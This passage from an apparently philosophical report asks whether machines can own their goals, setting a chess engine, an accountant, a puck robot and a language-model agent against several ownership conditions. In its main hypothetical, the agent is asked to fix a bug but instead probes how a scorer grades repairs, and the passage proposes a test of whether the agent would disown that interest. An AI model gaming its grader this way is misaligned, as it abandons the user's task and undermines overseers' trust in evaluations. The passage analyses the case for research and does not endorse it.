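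The man's original principles would still have influenced every change, and he wouldn't have chosen them. Someone with a different upbringing might revise just as carefully and end up with very different principles. But the regress depended on the assumption that a system must either receive a standard ready-made or choose it by a higher one. The man did neither, because he worked out his new standards from his old ones and his experiences.

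Gradual change supports the claim that a goal is the system's own only if the system's existing standards guide that change. A cult can change a recruit's beliefs one at a time, but the cult directs the changes. Similarly, training changes a network gradually, according to a reward or loss that people chose.

### Four cases

The conditions give different results for a chess engine, a conscientious employee, the puck robot and a language-model agent that departs from its instructions. The employee is an accountant whose manager tells her to close the books by Friday. The language-model agent is asked by a user to fix a bug in a program, but instead tries to find out how a scorer grades repairs. Most of the verdicts in this table are this report's own applications of the conditions, not judgments by the people who proposed them.

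| Condition for owning the goal | Chess engine | Accountant | Puck robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's purposes didn't cause it | No | No | No | No, if training caused it |
| Nobody imposed it from outside (Shea) | No | Yes, if it serves her own purposes | No | No |
| The system has unity of purpose (Shea) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Uncertain |
| The system can revise its standards (Totschnig, Yamada) | No | Yes | No | Uncertain |
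| It comes from self-maintenance (enactive accounts) | No | Indirectly | No | No |
| The system endorses it on reflection (Dung) | No | If she does | No | Uncertain |
| The system can change its end goals (Chai and Railton) | No | Yes | Only which square to aim for | Uncertain |

Dung, following Dennett, grants a chess engine goals in a minimal sense. But the engine can't question the value of winning, and it has no other goal that winning could help or hinder.

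The accountant is the hardest case for the argument from design. Her goal came from her manager, so by the first premise, read causally, it can't be hers. But she closes the books because she cares about getting them right, while a colleague given the same instruction might do it because he is afraid of the manager. *Agential Capacities in Context* (2026), a University of Turku workshop programme, summarises a talk by Marina Milyavskaya that draws a similar distinction between goals that feel meaningful and freely chosen and goals that feel like pressure. The pressure can also come from inside, as when someone works late out of guilt. The two accountants' goals have the same origin, so their origin can't explain why only one of them seems to have made the goal her own.

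A sceptic could answer that the accountant made the goal hers by connecting it to something she already cared about, such as careful work, and that machines have nothing like that to connect a goal to. This is better than the argument from design because the sceptic identifies what is missing. But it makes ownership depend on how a system's goals are connected, and a machine's goals could be connected in this way to some extent.

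The puck robot sets its own targets, but it has no other standard for judging whether learning progress is worth pursuing. If it could replace that standard at random, it would only become like the lottery program. Suppose engineers also gave it a drive to protect its joints. It might find that practising long shots wears them out, and develop a gentler way of pushing that it then practised for its own sake. It would then resemble the infant who learned to look for a smile. Popa would still trace the result to the engineers who chose the drives, but someone who thinks the toddler's games are her own, even though evolution supplied her curiosity, has less reason to do so.

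The accounts disagree most about the language-model agent. Its departure from the goal it was given doesn't show that the new goal is its own. An employee who ignores an instruction may have misheard it, may be following a habit from an earlier job, or may have decided that something else matters more. Only the last explanation gives much reason to say she is acting on a goal of her own. For an AI agent, the habit would correspond to an unintended goal from training.

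To test whether the agent endorses its interest in scorers, researchers could show it good evidence that the interest came from a quirk in its training, then let it edit the notes that guide its later sessions. Just asking it would be a poor test, because a model trained on human text can argue convincingly for either side. If the agent disowned the interest after seeing the evidence but carried on as before, its reflection would have had no effect on what it pursued. If it gave up the interest because the interest conflicted with other things it consistently pursued, that would be some evidence that it was revising its goals by its own standards. Those standards would still have come from training, much as the accountant's came from her upbringing.
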